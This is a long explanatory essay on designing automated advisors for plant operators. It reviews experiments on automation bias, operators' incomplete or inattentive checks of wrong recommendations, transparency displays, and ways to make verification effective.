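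A complete breakdown is also easier to handle than a wrong recommendation, because the operator can usually tell that the advice has stopped. The operator then needs the skill and knowledge to take over. When a recommendation is wrong, the operator first has to notice the error, which is harder if they haven't seen the data behind it. The icing and command experiments are therefore better evidence about advisors than the breakdown results.

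### The dispute over licensed operators

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the meta-analysis provided little evidence about complex workplaces. Only four of its 18 studies used participants who were not students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. The meta-analysis recorded no effect on awareness for three of the four, and the icing study supplied no awareness figure.

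Jamieson and Skraaning later ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They worked with a computerised assistant at four degrees of automation, starting with manual work. Awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The experiment also found none of the predicted effects on workload or on performance when something failed.

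The participants and the setting are a strength. Licensed operators know which readings to expect and have years of practice that students lack, and both could protect them. Plant faults are also a realistic test of automation, but this one does not show what crews do when the assistant is wrong. As Wickens and colleagues point out, a valve in the plant failed while the assistant kept working, and a working assistant may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. Every scenario also included a stuck valve, so the crews had reason to expect another after the first.

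The experiment was also small, with only eight crews, each working at all four degrees of automation. A standard paired test on a sample that size has only about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions. The difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the chance to reach 80%. Finding no effect on performance after a failure is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

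Small samples can't explain the rise in awareness, which Jamieson and Skraaning describe as large. Wickens and colleagues object to the measure, for which operators rated how important various plant readings had been after each scenario. They argue that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The criticism is fair, though the measure still captures something useful for verification, since operators need to know which readings to check. It does not show that they had checked those readings or knew their values. The crews may also have worked out what had happened by the end of a scenario, before they gave their ratings.

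The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect better. As the degree of automation rose, they reported more problems with being "out of the loop", meaning cut off from what the automation was doing. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because performance had not changed, and Wickens and colleagues criticise them for it. Operators can misjudge their own performance, but the performance data had so little statistical power that the ratings deserved more weight.

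In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning still warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. They are right that designers should not treat the student results as established for licensed crews. But their tally of studies with non-students has a weakness similar to their experiment's. The meta-analysis treated every statistically non-significant difference as a tie, so a small study could easily score zero even if automation had an effect. Their tally also records the icing study only for routine performance. That study is the best evidence here that professional experience does not remove the danger, because wrong recommendations hurt the performance of commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator.

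More recent work in the nuclear industry has not settled the matter. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) still list lower workload, lost awareness and misplaced trust as possible effects of automation in nuclear plants. Follow-up experiments at the Halden research project in Norway concern what the researchers call systemic failures, such as a faulty sensor that causes the automation to behave erratically, or automation that hides a failing component. Operators in these experiments work alone at a compact reactor simulator (Skraaning, 2024, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*). These experiments are closer to the problem of unseen inputs because the automation can go wrong while its software works as designed.

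### Software that acts unless stopped

Letting the software act after a delay saves time but can lead to more mistakes. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) asked each participant to supervise four simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets in a limited time. They compared four levels of support, at a slow and a fast pace of changes to the plan. The most automated level, which acted unless the participant intervened, gave the best results on several measures, but the drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake.

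The worst overall performance came from the level below, which predicted periods of overload and suggested ways to relieve them. Participants who saw these predictions on a timeline tried to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and became overwhelmed. So reducing automation does not always help, especially if the operator then has more to think about than time allows.

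An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) gave a more favourable result. Manzey and colleagues report that people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it coped better after it failed completely than people whose aid only recommended actions. The veto group had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. A veto deadline may encourage checking, but the cause is unclear because the groups worked under different time pressure and practice affected the results.

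Other evidence favours leaving the last step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and the pilot either kept control of firing or left it to the computer too. Pilots who kept control responded faster on a monitoring task. This suggests that carrying out the action helps keep a person attentive, but it does not show that the pilots checked whether the computer had identified the right target.

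### AI agents

The older experiments mostly used aids that made errors at random and at a fixed rate, so participants could learn how often an aid failed but not when. Experienced operators can often learn when an advisor is unreliable, for instance during start-up, so they could be better at catching errors than the experiments suggest. If the advisor learns from data, however, its pattern of errors may depend on inputs the operator doesn't see, and it may change after retraining.

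AI agents add another difficulty because they can choose their own data and pass work to other agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Under the 2000 model, this could count as moderate automation of choice, since the commander still decides. But the agents also choose the data the options are based on, and the commander cannot practically read everything they scanned.

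Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and argue that agents weaken the assumptions behind them. They warn that opaque reasoning, changing behaviour and delegation make it harder for operators to understand the system and leave them less time to intervene. They did not run experiments with operators, and they left the assessment of human supervision to later research. Their argument gives designers a reason to limit how an agent gathers and analyses data, as well as what it chooses. The required minimum set of readings for each type of recommendation is one such limit.

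### What speaks for each option

A designer can choose different options for different tasks. The advisor could recommend a response to a failing pump, where the operator can see every necessary reading, but only gather data on an exchanger whose coolant temperature isn't on any screen. It could also do more of the work when the operator is busy and less when the plant is quiet. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo favour this approach, called adaptive automation, and report that it improved performance and awareness in simulations with several unmanned vehicles. Critics object that it makes the system less predictable. An operator who already can't see some of the advisor's inputs would also have to keep track of how much the advisor is doing, so fixed rules for each type of recommendation are probably the better place to start.

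Fixed rules need not put every function on one scale. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had defined rigid levels of cockpit automation. Several airlines dropped the levels after finding that pilots switched functions on and off in combinations that did not fit a simple hierarchy. In a plant, writing down what the advisor does at each stage for each type of recommendation is more useful than assigning it an overall level.

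Gathering data keeps the operator most aware of the inputs, because the operator sees the actual readings and has to interpret them. The unranked list in the command experiment also caused no measurable loss when it was wrong. But the operator does not know what the software left out. If it selects the readings that have changed most, it may omit a coolant temperature that has drifted slowly for a week. Gathering also makes little use of faint patterns across dozens of measurements, which a person is unlikely to spot even when all the measurements are on the screen. It suits decisions that leave time to think and depend on a handful of readings, and advisors that have not yet proved reliable.

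A diagnosis can use all 600 measurements, and it is a claim about the plant that the operator can test. The operator still has to consider how bad the fouling is and what else the plant needs before choosing a response. But the operator can do this without looking at the readings behind the diagnosis, and the icing study shows that a wrong diagnosis can mislead even professionals. Diagnosis is a sensible default when the operator can access the necessary readings and has a few minutes to respond.

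A recommendation gives the operator less information about the inputs. "Cut the feed by a fifth" could be the right response to fouling, warm coolant or a weak coolant pump, so an operator who sees only the recommendation doesn't know which readings would confirm it. The advisor should therefore always give the diagnosis as well. Recommendations still made decisions faster and more accurate when the advice was right, and in the illustration above they reduced the total number of errors. They are most useful when time is short, the advisor has a good record in the same plant conditions and the operator can undo the action.

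Software that acts unless the operator stops it leaves the operator the least time to look at the inputs. Checking the exchanger requires five readings, which take 25 seconds at five seconds each, even if all of them are on screens. That leaves only five of the 30 seconds to notice the announcement and decide. Once the software has cut the feed, the readings change and it becomes harder to tell whether the exchanger was fouling, so the software should at least save the readings from just before it acted. This option makes sense when damage would occur before a person could respond, and when an unnecessary action has minor consequences and is easy to reverse. A fouling exchanger usually gets worse over days or weeks, so the plant gains almost nothing from this option.

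## Make the operator's checks effective

Telling operators to check every recommendation is not a sufficient safeguard, because they can open every reading that would expose an error and still miss it. The best evidence comes from experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology with the simulated space capsule, in which students had access to all the data they needed.

### Complete checks that missed the error

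The simulated life-support system normally keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits by itself. When a valve or sensor fails, an alarm comes on and a clock starts. The participant has to identify the fault and order the matching repair, which takes 60 seconds. Meanwhile, they have to control the affected subsystem by hand. If they order the wrong repair, the alarm stays on and the manual work continues. Participants also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking a diagnosis takes time from other work.

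Tank levels, flows and history graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, so Manzey and colleagues could log every reading a participant opened between the alarm and the repair order. They calculated the percentage of the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis that the participant had opened, so opening three out of four scored 75%. For the hardest faults, the score also counted the interventions needed to tell two diagnoses apart.

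Their first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second group's aid diagnosed faults, the third's also listed actions to take, and the fourth's also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aids worked only in blocks 2 to 4, where they diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed a 19th. The researchers had told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

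Before the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share stayed steady from block to block. They opened fewer of the useful but unnecessary readings over time, which saved effort without harming their diagnoses.

| Group | Diagnosed the extra fault wrongly |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
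| Diagnosis, with actions carried out on confirmation | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 unaided students did so. The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant. When the aids were right, they raised correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for the unaided group in the same blocks. On these figures, an aid would still reduce total misdiagnoses unless it was wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

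Of the 18 aided students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading. The other 24 aided students rejected the diagnosis. If all 24 had also opened every necessary reading, 24 of the 35 students who made a complete check, or 69%, caught the error. The rate is at most 69%, because some of the 24 may have rejected the diagnosis without a complete check.

The two groups of students did differ in how long they spent on each reading, but only when the aid was wrong. Those who caught the error then slowed down sharply, while the others kept to their usual pace. Those who missed the error seem to have opened the right data without taking it in, which is known as looking without seeing.

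Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation. In the last block, when the students worked without an aid again, they diagnosed faults as accurately as in the first block, and faster. Students who had carried out the actions themselves had also become better at keeping the oxygen level within its limits, while those whose aid had carried them out had become slightly worse. In the short term, then, the students lost practice only in the part of the work that the aid had taken over.

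### Three ways a check can fail

A fast check could also mean that a student noticed the contradiction and quickly decided to trust the aid. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested this in a second experiment, which the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues reports in more detail. All 88 students used the aid that carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to one another, and compared the answers with the log.

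Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis, for three different reasons.

| Reason | Evidence from the log and the answers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | Did not open every necessary reading | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | Opened every necessary reading but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Discounting contrary data | Opened the readings and reported them correctly, but followed the aid anyway | 1 |

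Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. It had been much lower, but they would have seen the standard level if the aid had been right. The fourth could not recall how two readings related, although the log showed that he had opened both. The student who discounted the data could give no clear reason. Ordinary forgetfulness does not explain the pattern well, because only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error could not recall all the necessary readings.

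The students answered the questions after the decision, so their answers don't fully show whether a student never took in a reading or later misremembered it to fit the decision. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found similar memory errors in pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpit displays. The pilots took part in flight scenarios that gave them opportunities to follow wrong automated advice. When they later described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been present. An operator who says after an incident that the coolant flow was normal may therefore be sincere but wrong, so investigators need the log of what was on the screen as well as the operator's account.

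The balance between the three reasons varies from study to study. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a similar simulation in which 74% of 23 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Only about a fifth of those students had made a complete check. During the session's first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, students who later caught the error opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Incomplete checks caused most of the errors in this study, probably because these students checked much less than those in the later experiments. As checks become more thorough, looking without seeing will probably account for more of the remaining errors.

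People can also give a check more attention than they normally do. The Berlin group had 32 students work with the simulation once by day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, which half the students did by day and half at night. Seven of the 16 students tested by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 tested at night. At night the students opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and spent about three seconds longer on each check.

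The researchers suggest that tired students were more careful because they knew they were more likely to make mistakes. The result suggests that the daytime students could have checked more carefully than they did. It doesn't justify using tired operators, because at night the students reported more effort and responded more slowly to the icon, and those whose aid had carried out the actions had more trouble when they returned to manual work.

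The three reasons for failure can be put into a simple formula. Suppose an operator catches wrong advice only by opening every necessary reading, taking in what the readings show and acting on the contradiction. The chance of catching the error is then

*o* × *s* × *a*,

where *o* is the chance that the operator opens every necessary reading, *s* is the chance that the operator then takes them in, and *a* is the chance that the operator then acts on them. The table uses invented figures.

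| | *o* | *s* | *a* | Wrong advice caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 70% | 95% | 53% |
| More complete checks | 95% | 70% | 95% | 63% |
| More attentive checks | 80% | 90% | 95% | 68% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 95% | 81% |

Making the readings easier to open mainly improves *o*, so operators will still miss many errors if they don't take in what they open. If a necessary reading isn't on any screen, *o* is zero. The operator may still catch some errors from the other readings, but attention and training can't make the check complete.

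### From students to control rooms

The students in the Berlin experiments had better access to data than many operators have. They could open every necessary reading with a click, and when the aid was wrong, the readings clearly contradicted it. The experiments therefore don't directly test a larger gap between the advisor's data and the operator's, but they show that access to all the data would not be enough to make the operator's checks effective.

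In other respects, the students may have been at a disadvantage compared with licensed operators, who have far more practice and face serious consequences for an error. However, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals.

The error rates are a poor guide to what would happen in a plant, because they varied widely even though the Berlin simulations were similar. A wrong diagnosis misled 43% of the aided students in the first experiment, 12.5% of the students in the second and 74% of those in the study by Bahner and colleagues. The ways the checks failed are more likely to recur in a plant, because they depend on how people divide their attention and what they expect to see. A plant would need its own simulator trials to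 find out which kind of failure is most common among its operators.

### Instructions, reminders and a second person

The obvious remedies are to order operators to check the advisor, remind them on the screen or give them a colleague. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested all three with 144 students who did a simple flying task alone or in pairs. Software gave them instructions on when to respond to gauges and to points on a map, and six of each crew's instructions were wrong. The gauges and map, which the students knew were always accurate, were on the same screen.

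Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. The training also came in three versions. One group of students learned that they could check the instructions, and a second group learned that they must check them. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what errors this causes and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
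|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learned about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the training about errors made a statistically significant difference, and even the students who received it followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The order to check, the reminder and the second person had no significant effect. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so a colleague who only had to check the advice might do better.

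Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from telling some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. In an earlier experiment by Skitka, students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). These correlations don't show that feeling responsible causes better checking, because careful people may be more likely to feel responsible. Changing the check itself will probably improve checking more than telling operators that they are accountable.

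### Ask for fewer and cheaper checks

The students in the first Berlin experiment checked less completely when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults that needed two readings, 93.1% for those that needed three or four, and 91.1% for those that also needed interventions in the system. For the hardest faults, the students whose aid carried out the actions completed fewer of the steps than students in the other aided groups. Most of them opened the readings but left out the interventions. Operators are therefore likely to skip a check that requires them to disturb the plant.

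*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier work showing that people are more likely to trust automation too much when it is harder to verify. It also reports that people who put more effort into verification accept fewer wrong recommendations. A designer can use both findings by making the data easy to reach, so that the operator's effort goes into interpreting the readings.

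The time a check takes also determines how many recommendations an operator can reasonably check. If *t* is the time per check, *p* the share of advice that is wrong and *d* the share of wrong advice that the check catches, the operator spends on average

*t* / (*p* × *d*)

for each error caught. Suppose the advisor in the chemical plant is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 70% of the errors. The operator then catches one error in about 29 checks.

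| Time per check | Advisor wrong 5% of the time | Advisor wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 57 minutes per error caught | 4 hours 46 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 14 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |

Nearly five hours of checking to catch one error may be worthwhile if the error would damage a reactor vessel, but not if it would slightly raise the steam bill. A plant can require a full check when a recommendation would be hard to undo, or when the advisor has a poor record with that type of advice or in those operating conditions. For other recommendations, the operator can accept the advice after a quick look, and an engineer can check a random sample later to see whether skipping the full check is still safe.

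The evidence for making checks easier is stronger than the evidence for reducing their number. The Berlin results link the work a check takes to how completely people carry it out, although harder faults also differed in other ways. None of these experiments let people skip the check on some recommendations to see whether they checked the others better. Easier checks could make operators more likely to look at readings without taking them in, if they get used to glancing at a row that nearly always agrees with the advice.

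### Have the operator write a prediction first

In the false memories of both the nitrogen flow and the pilots' cues, people reported what they expected to find. Once a diagnosis is on the screen, the operator expects the readings to match it, and an inattentive check can seem to confirm it. The students without an aid had no diagnosis to mislead them, and nearly all of them interpreted the same fault correctly.

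One way to preserve some of that independence is to have the operator write a short prediction before seeing the advice, which works only if the screen holds the advice back until then. For the heat exchanger, the procedure could be:

1. The advisor announces that it has a recommendation about the exchanger, but does not say what it is.
2. The operator reads the necessary values and writes down the most important ones, such as the outlet temperature and the coolant flow.
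3. The operator writes what is probably wrong and what should happen to the readings next.
4. The advisor shows its diagnosis and recommendation, and the operator compares them with the note.

Suppose the operator writes "outlet 4 degrees high, coolant flow normal, probably fouling", and the advisor then reports that the coolant pump is failing. The written flow reading contradicts the advice, so the operator is less likely to misremember the flow as low. The software can also compare the operator's written values with the sensor readings. If they often differ, the operator is probably not reading the display carefully.

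The support for this procedure is indirect, because none of these experiments tested a written prediction. The unaided students' results make it plausible, but writing a note is not the same as doing the whole diagnosis alone. If operators only had to tick a box, the procedure would probably help no more than the word "Verify" did in Skitka's experiment. A written prediction also does little to prevent discounting, since an operator can write down the right reading and still defer to the advisor.

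Written predictions also have drawbacks. They take time, and part of an advisor's value is faster diagnosis, so they suit decisions that can wait a few minutes. They could also make operators cling to their first guess. This is especially risky when the advisor uses inputs the operator can't see, because it may have detected an early fault that doesn't yet show in the operator's readings. The operator would write "normal" and might then reject a good warning. When the prediction and the advisor disagree, the operator should therefore check further, such as by calling someone who can read a local gauge, rather than automatically reject the advice.

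### Rehearse wrong advice in training

The second Berlin experiment also tested whether people check better after they have seen the aid fail. The researchers divided the 88 students into four groups of 22. Only two groups received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

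| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| **Total** | **9 of 44 (20.4%)** | **2 of 44 (4.5%)** |

The overall difference is large, but it rests on only 11 errors and is right at the usual threshold of significance in an exact test (*p* ≈ 0.05). Nearly all of it comes from the groups that had only five correct diagnoses in between. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 3 and 2. The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, but the groups are too small to rule out that the protection fades.

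The results for checking were more encouraging. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted the whole session, and the more thorough students did not take significantly longer to check. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly as it recovered. A questionnaire about trust may therefore be a poor measure of how well operators check.

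Earlier work in Berlin also supports this kind of training. Students who saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. The kind of failure used in training matters, though. Bahner and colleagues found that training with missed alarms did not make students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since two of the students who had seen the advisor fail still followed its next wrong recommendation. Their conclusion is a good reason not to substitute training for better checks. The experiment also compressed months of plant operation into one session, and in a plant an operator might see hundreds of correct recommendations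 between failures. Until there is better evidence, repeating the rehearsals regularly would be safer than relying on a single demonstration when the advisor is installed.

The rehearsals should take place in a simulator, because an operator in a running plant could act on the deliberately wrong advice. They should include wrong recommendations of each important type, and enough correct ones that trainees cannot pass by rejecting everything. After a decision, the trainer can stop the simulation, ask what the readings showed and then bring up the log. An operator who is sure that the coolant flow was normal, and then sees that it was not, learns more directly than from a lecture that people can look at a reading without taking it in. The trainer can also explain the common errors in the same sessions, since that was the only training that helped in Skitka's experiment.

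Some of the scenarios should leave out a necessary reading. Without the coolant inlet temperature, for example, operators cannot distinguish fouling from warm coolant, however carefully they check the other readings. They should recognise that they cannot verify the advice from the control room, and either get the missing reading or choose an action that is safe under both diagnoses.

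## Show the operator the data behind the advice

A designer can show the operator the data behind a recommendation in several forms. In the invented chemical plant, a report that a heat exchanger is fouling could come with any of these:

- Raw inputs: the readings themselves, either the five needed to confirm fouling or, in principle, all 600.
- A ranked subset: the dozen readings that contributed most to the diagnosis.
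- An explanation: "The outlet temperature is rising at a steady flow."
- A confidence figure: "Fouling, 85%."

The designer also chooses whether the operator sees the data before, with or after the recommendation. Researchers use "transparency" to mean that the operator can see what data the advisor used, how it produced the recommendation and how certain the recommendation is.

### The Mars landing studies

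Few experiments have compared people who can see an advisor's inputs with people who can't. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two online studies that made this comparison, with 90 people in each. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe or abort. Their advisor, an "AI Mission Computer", was a script with every answer fixed in advance.

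The landing plan depended on the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. One group of participants never saw these three inputs. A second group looked at a screen for each input, and a third also answered a simple question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. The two groups that saw the inputs then judged whether conditions were safe or risky, and learned the computer's assessment.

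The rest of the procedure was the same for everyone and had no time limit. For each of ten landings, participants:

1. looked at six charts of the planned descent, with the safe and dangerous ranges shaded
2. decided whether to land or abort
3. saw the computer's recommendation
4. made a final decision.

In the first study the computer was always right. In the second it was right 60% of the time. It failed in particular weather conditions, and participants had to discover those conditions for themselves.

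| | Advisor always right | Advisor right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before seeing the advice, without inputs | 60–85% | 60–75% |
| Agreement before seeing the advice, with inputs | 80–95% | 55–70% |
| Effect of inputs on that agreement | Significant (*p* = 0.0001) | Not significant (*p* = 0.21) |
| Effect on final agreement, all landings | Not significant (*p* = 0.93) | Not significant (*p* = 0.08) |
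| Effect on final agreement when the advice was wrong | Does not apply | Significant (*p* = 0.0006) |

With the accurate advisor, people who had seen the inputs made better decisions on their own. But final agreement with the computer was about 90% whether or not people had seen the inputs, because those who hadn't were more likely to change their decision to match the computer's. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh call this over-reliance in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, an earlier report on the first study. That is hard to accept because the advisor never made a mistake, so everyone who switched to its answer switched to the right one.

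In the second study, which is the better test, seeing the inputs significantly reduced agreement with wrong recommendations. But even the participants who had worked with the inputs most still followed around 40% of the wrong recommendations, although they had unlimited time and the researchers had designed the errors so that beginners could detect them. Seeing the inputs also raised mental demand and effort, and had no significant effect on trust in the computer.

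These results bear directly on inputs the operator doesn't see. However, three inputs are far fewer than 600, and an operator under time pressure might not have time for the extra mental work. The comparison is also flawed because people who saw the inputs also learned the computer's verdict on the conditions, which was always correct, even in the second study. Knowing that conditions are risky is a good reason to reject advice to land, even for someone who didn't understand the weather screen. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the verdict. If so, an advisor that reports its intermediate conclusions separately could help operators notice when its recommendation doesn't follow from them.

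Srivastava and colleagues describe their technique as showing the data before the advice, but their studies do not test whether the order matters. Every participant made a decision before seeing the advice, and the comparison group never saw the inputs, so the results show the value of seeing the data rather than of seeing them first. The argument for showing the data first is that someone who gets an explanation after the advice has to work backwards from the conclusion. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that the Berlin students without an aid seldom misread the fault that misled the others. If a decision can wait a few minutes, showing the data first has little downside. For an urgent recommendation, the screen should show both at once.

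### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the most widely used guide to what an advisor should show. It adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to describe what an operator needs to know about an automated agent.

| Level | What the operator sees | Heat exchanger example |
|---|---|---|
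| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed action | "Exchanger fouling. Cut the feed by a fifth." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Outlet temperature rising at steady flow. Output must stay above 70%." |
| 3 | The predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Without the cut, the outlet reaches its limit in six hours. Confidence 85%." |

In Endsley's account each level builds on the one below, but here the levels are separate kinds of information. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase the operator's workload, though software could partly offset this by calculating figures such as the chance of success. They did not expect trust to rise in every case, because an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

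None of the model's three levels requires the display to show the readings behind the advice. The messages in the table satisfy all three levels, but an operator who read them would still not know the temperature of the coolant entering the exchanger, which is needed to tell fouling from warm coolant.

The best-known test of the model had favourable results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a back-up, and in three missions out of eight it was wrong. Participants performed better as the display became more transparent, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. But the agent was wrong because it had not considered outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence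 reports. Transparency may have helped participants notice these omissions. An operator who knows less than the advisor has fewer chances to do that.

The effects on awareness have been less consistent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats and monitored the robot through four versions of its display. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state modestly better with all three levels on the screen than with two. The fuller display included the robot's own forecasts, so some of the improvement in prediction may have come from remembering what was on the screen. Participants' perception of basic facts about the robot, such as its surroundings and resources, did not improve. This null result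 matters most here because perception is the level of awareness that operators lose when they can't see the inputs. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier robot experiment in which transparency helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their situation awareness.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, with no clear effect on workload or response time. In some experiments by Wright and colleagues, however, adding further information made performance worse. Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about later work, including van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) and Tatasciore and Loft (2025). They find that transparency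 tends to improve awareness, performance and how accurately people use automation, but some versions demand more mental effort, the effects vary by task, and the evidence for the models behind them is inconclusive.

Richard and colleagues also warn that explanations can increase over-reliance, especially when they are hard to follow or merely make the advice sound more plausible. The explanation "The outlet temperature is rising at a steady flow" fits both a fouled exchanger and a clean one with warm coolant. An operator who reads it may feel they have checked the diagnosis when they have only learned the advisor's reason for it.

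### Why the screen cannot show everything

A designer concerned that explanations can mislead could instead show all 600 readings and let the operator judge, but the values would change long before the operator had read them all.

Another problem is that some readings are always a little unusual, even in a healthy plant. If each reading is outside its normal range 1% of the time, and the readings vary independently, the chance that at least one of *n* readings looks abnormal is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*.

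| Readings on the screen | Chance that at least one looks abnormal | Average number that look abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 600 | 99.8% | 6 |

An operator who searches 600 readings for something that supports the advisor's diagnosis will often find it, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Readings in a real plant move together, so abnormal ones would appear in clusters, and a cluster may look more convincing than a single abnormal reading.

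Some evidence from another field supports showing less. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues with two visual aids for military intelligence. One aid highlighted every person and vehicle in a scene. The other highlighted only the most relevant elements, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the selective aid. That result depends on the aid choosing the right elements, and an advisor that has misdiagnosed the fault may highlight the wrong ones.

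### What a ranked subset leaves out

Many tools rank inputs by how much each contributed to the advisor's conclusion. The ranking helps an engineer understand why the advisor diagnosed fouling. It is less useful to an operator who wants to know whether the diagnosis is right, because it puts the evidence the advisor relied on first. If the advisor has given too little weight to the coolant temperature, that reading will be far down the list just when the operator needs it.

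The list can also leave out much of the evidence for the diagnosis. For example, if each input's contribution is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the second input contributes half as much as the first, and the third a third as much. The top 12 of 600 inputs then account for 44% of the total, and the top 40 for 61%. An operator who looks at all 12 and finds them unconvincing has seen less than half of the evidence. The screen should therefore show what share of the total the visible rows represent.

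These rankings can also be unstable. Srivastava and colleagues note that with common methods such as SHAP, small changes in the inputs can change the explanation dramatically. Two reports about the same exchanger, made a minute apart, could list different readings even though nothing important had happened.

For verification, it is better to rank readings by how well they distinguish the advisor's diagnosis from the likely alternatives. The table compares fouling and warm coolant.

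| Reading | Now | Expected if fouling | Expected if the coolant is warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coolant inlet temperature** | **High** | **Normal** | **High** |
| Process stream, outlet temperature | High | High | High |
| Process stream, inlet temperature | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Process stream, flow | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Coolant flow | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Four of the five readings fit both explanations, so an operator who reads only those four will see nothing that conflicts with the advisor's explanation. The fifth reading does conflict with it and should go at the top.

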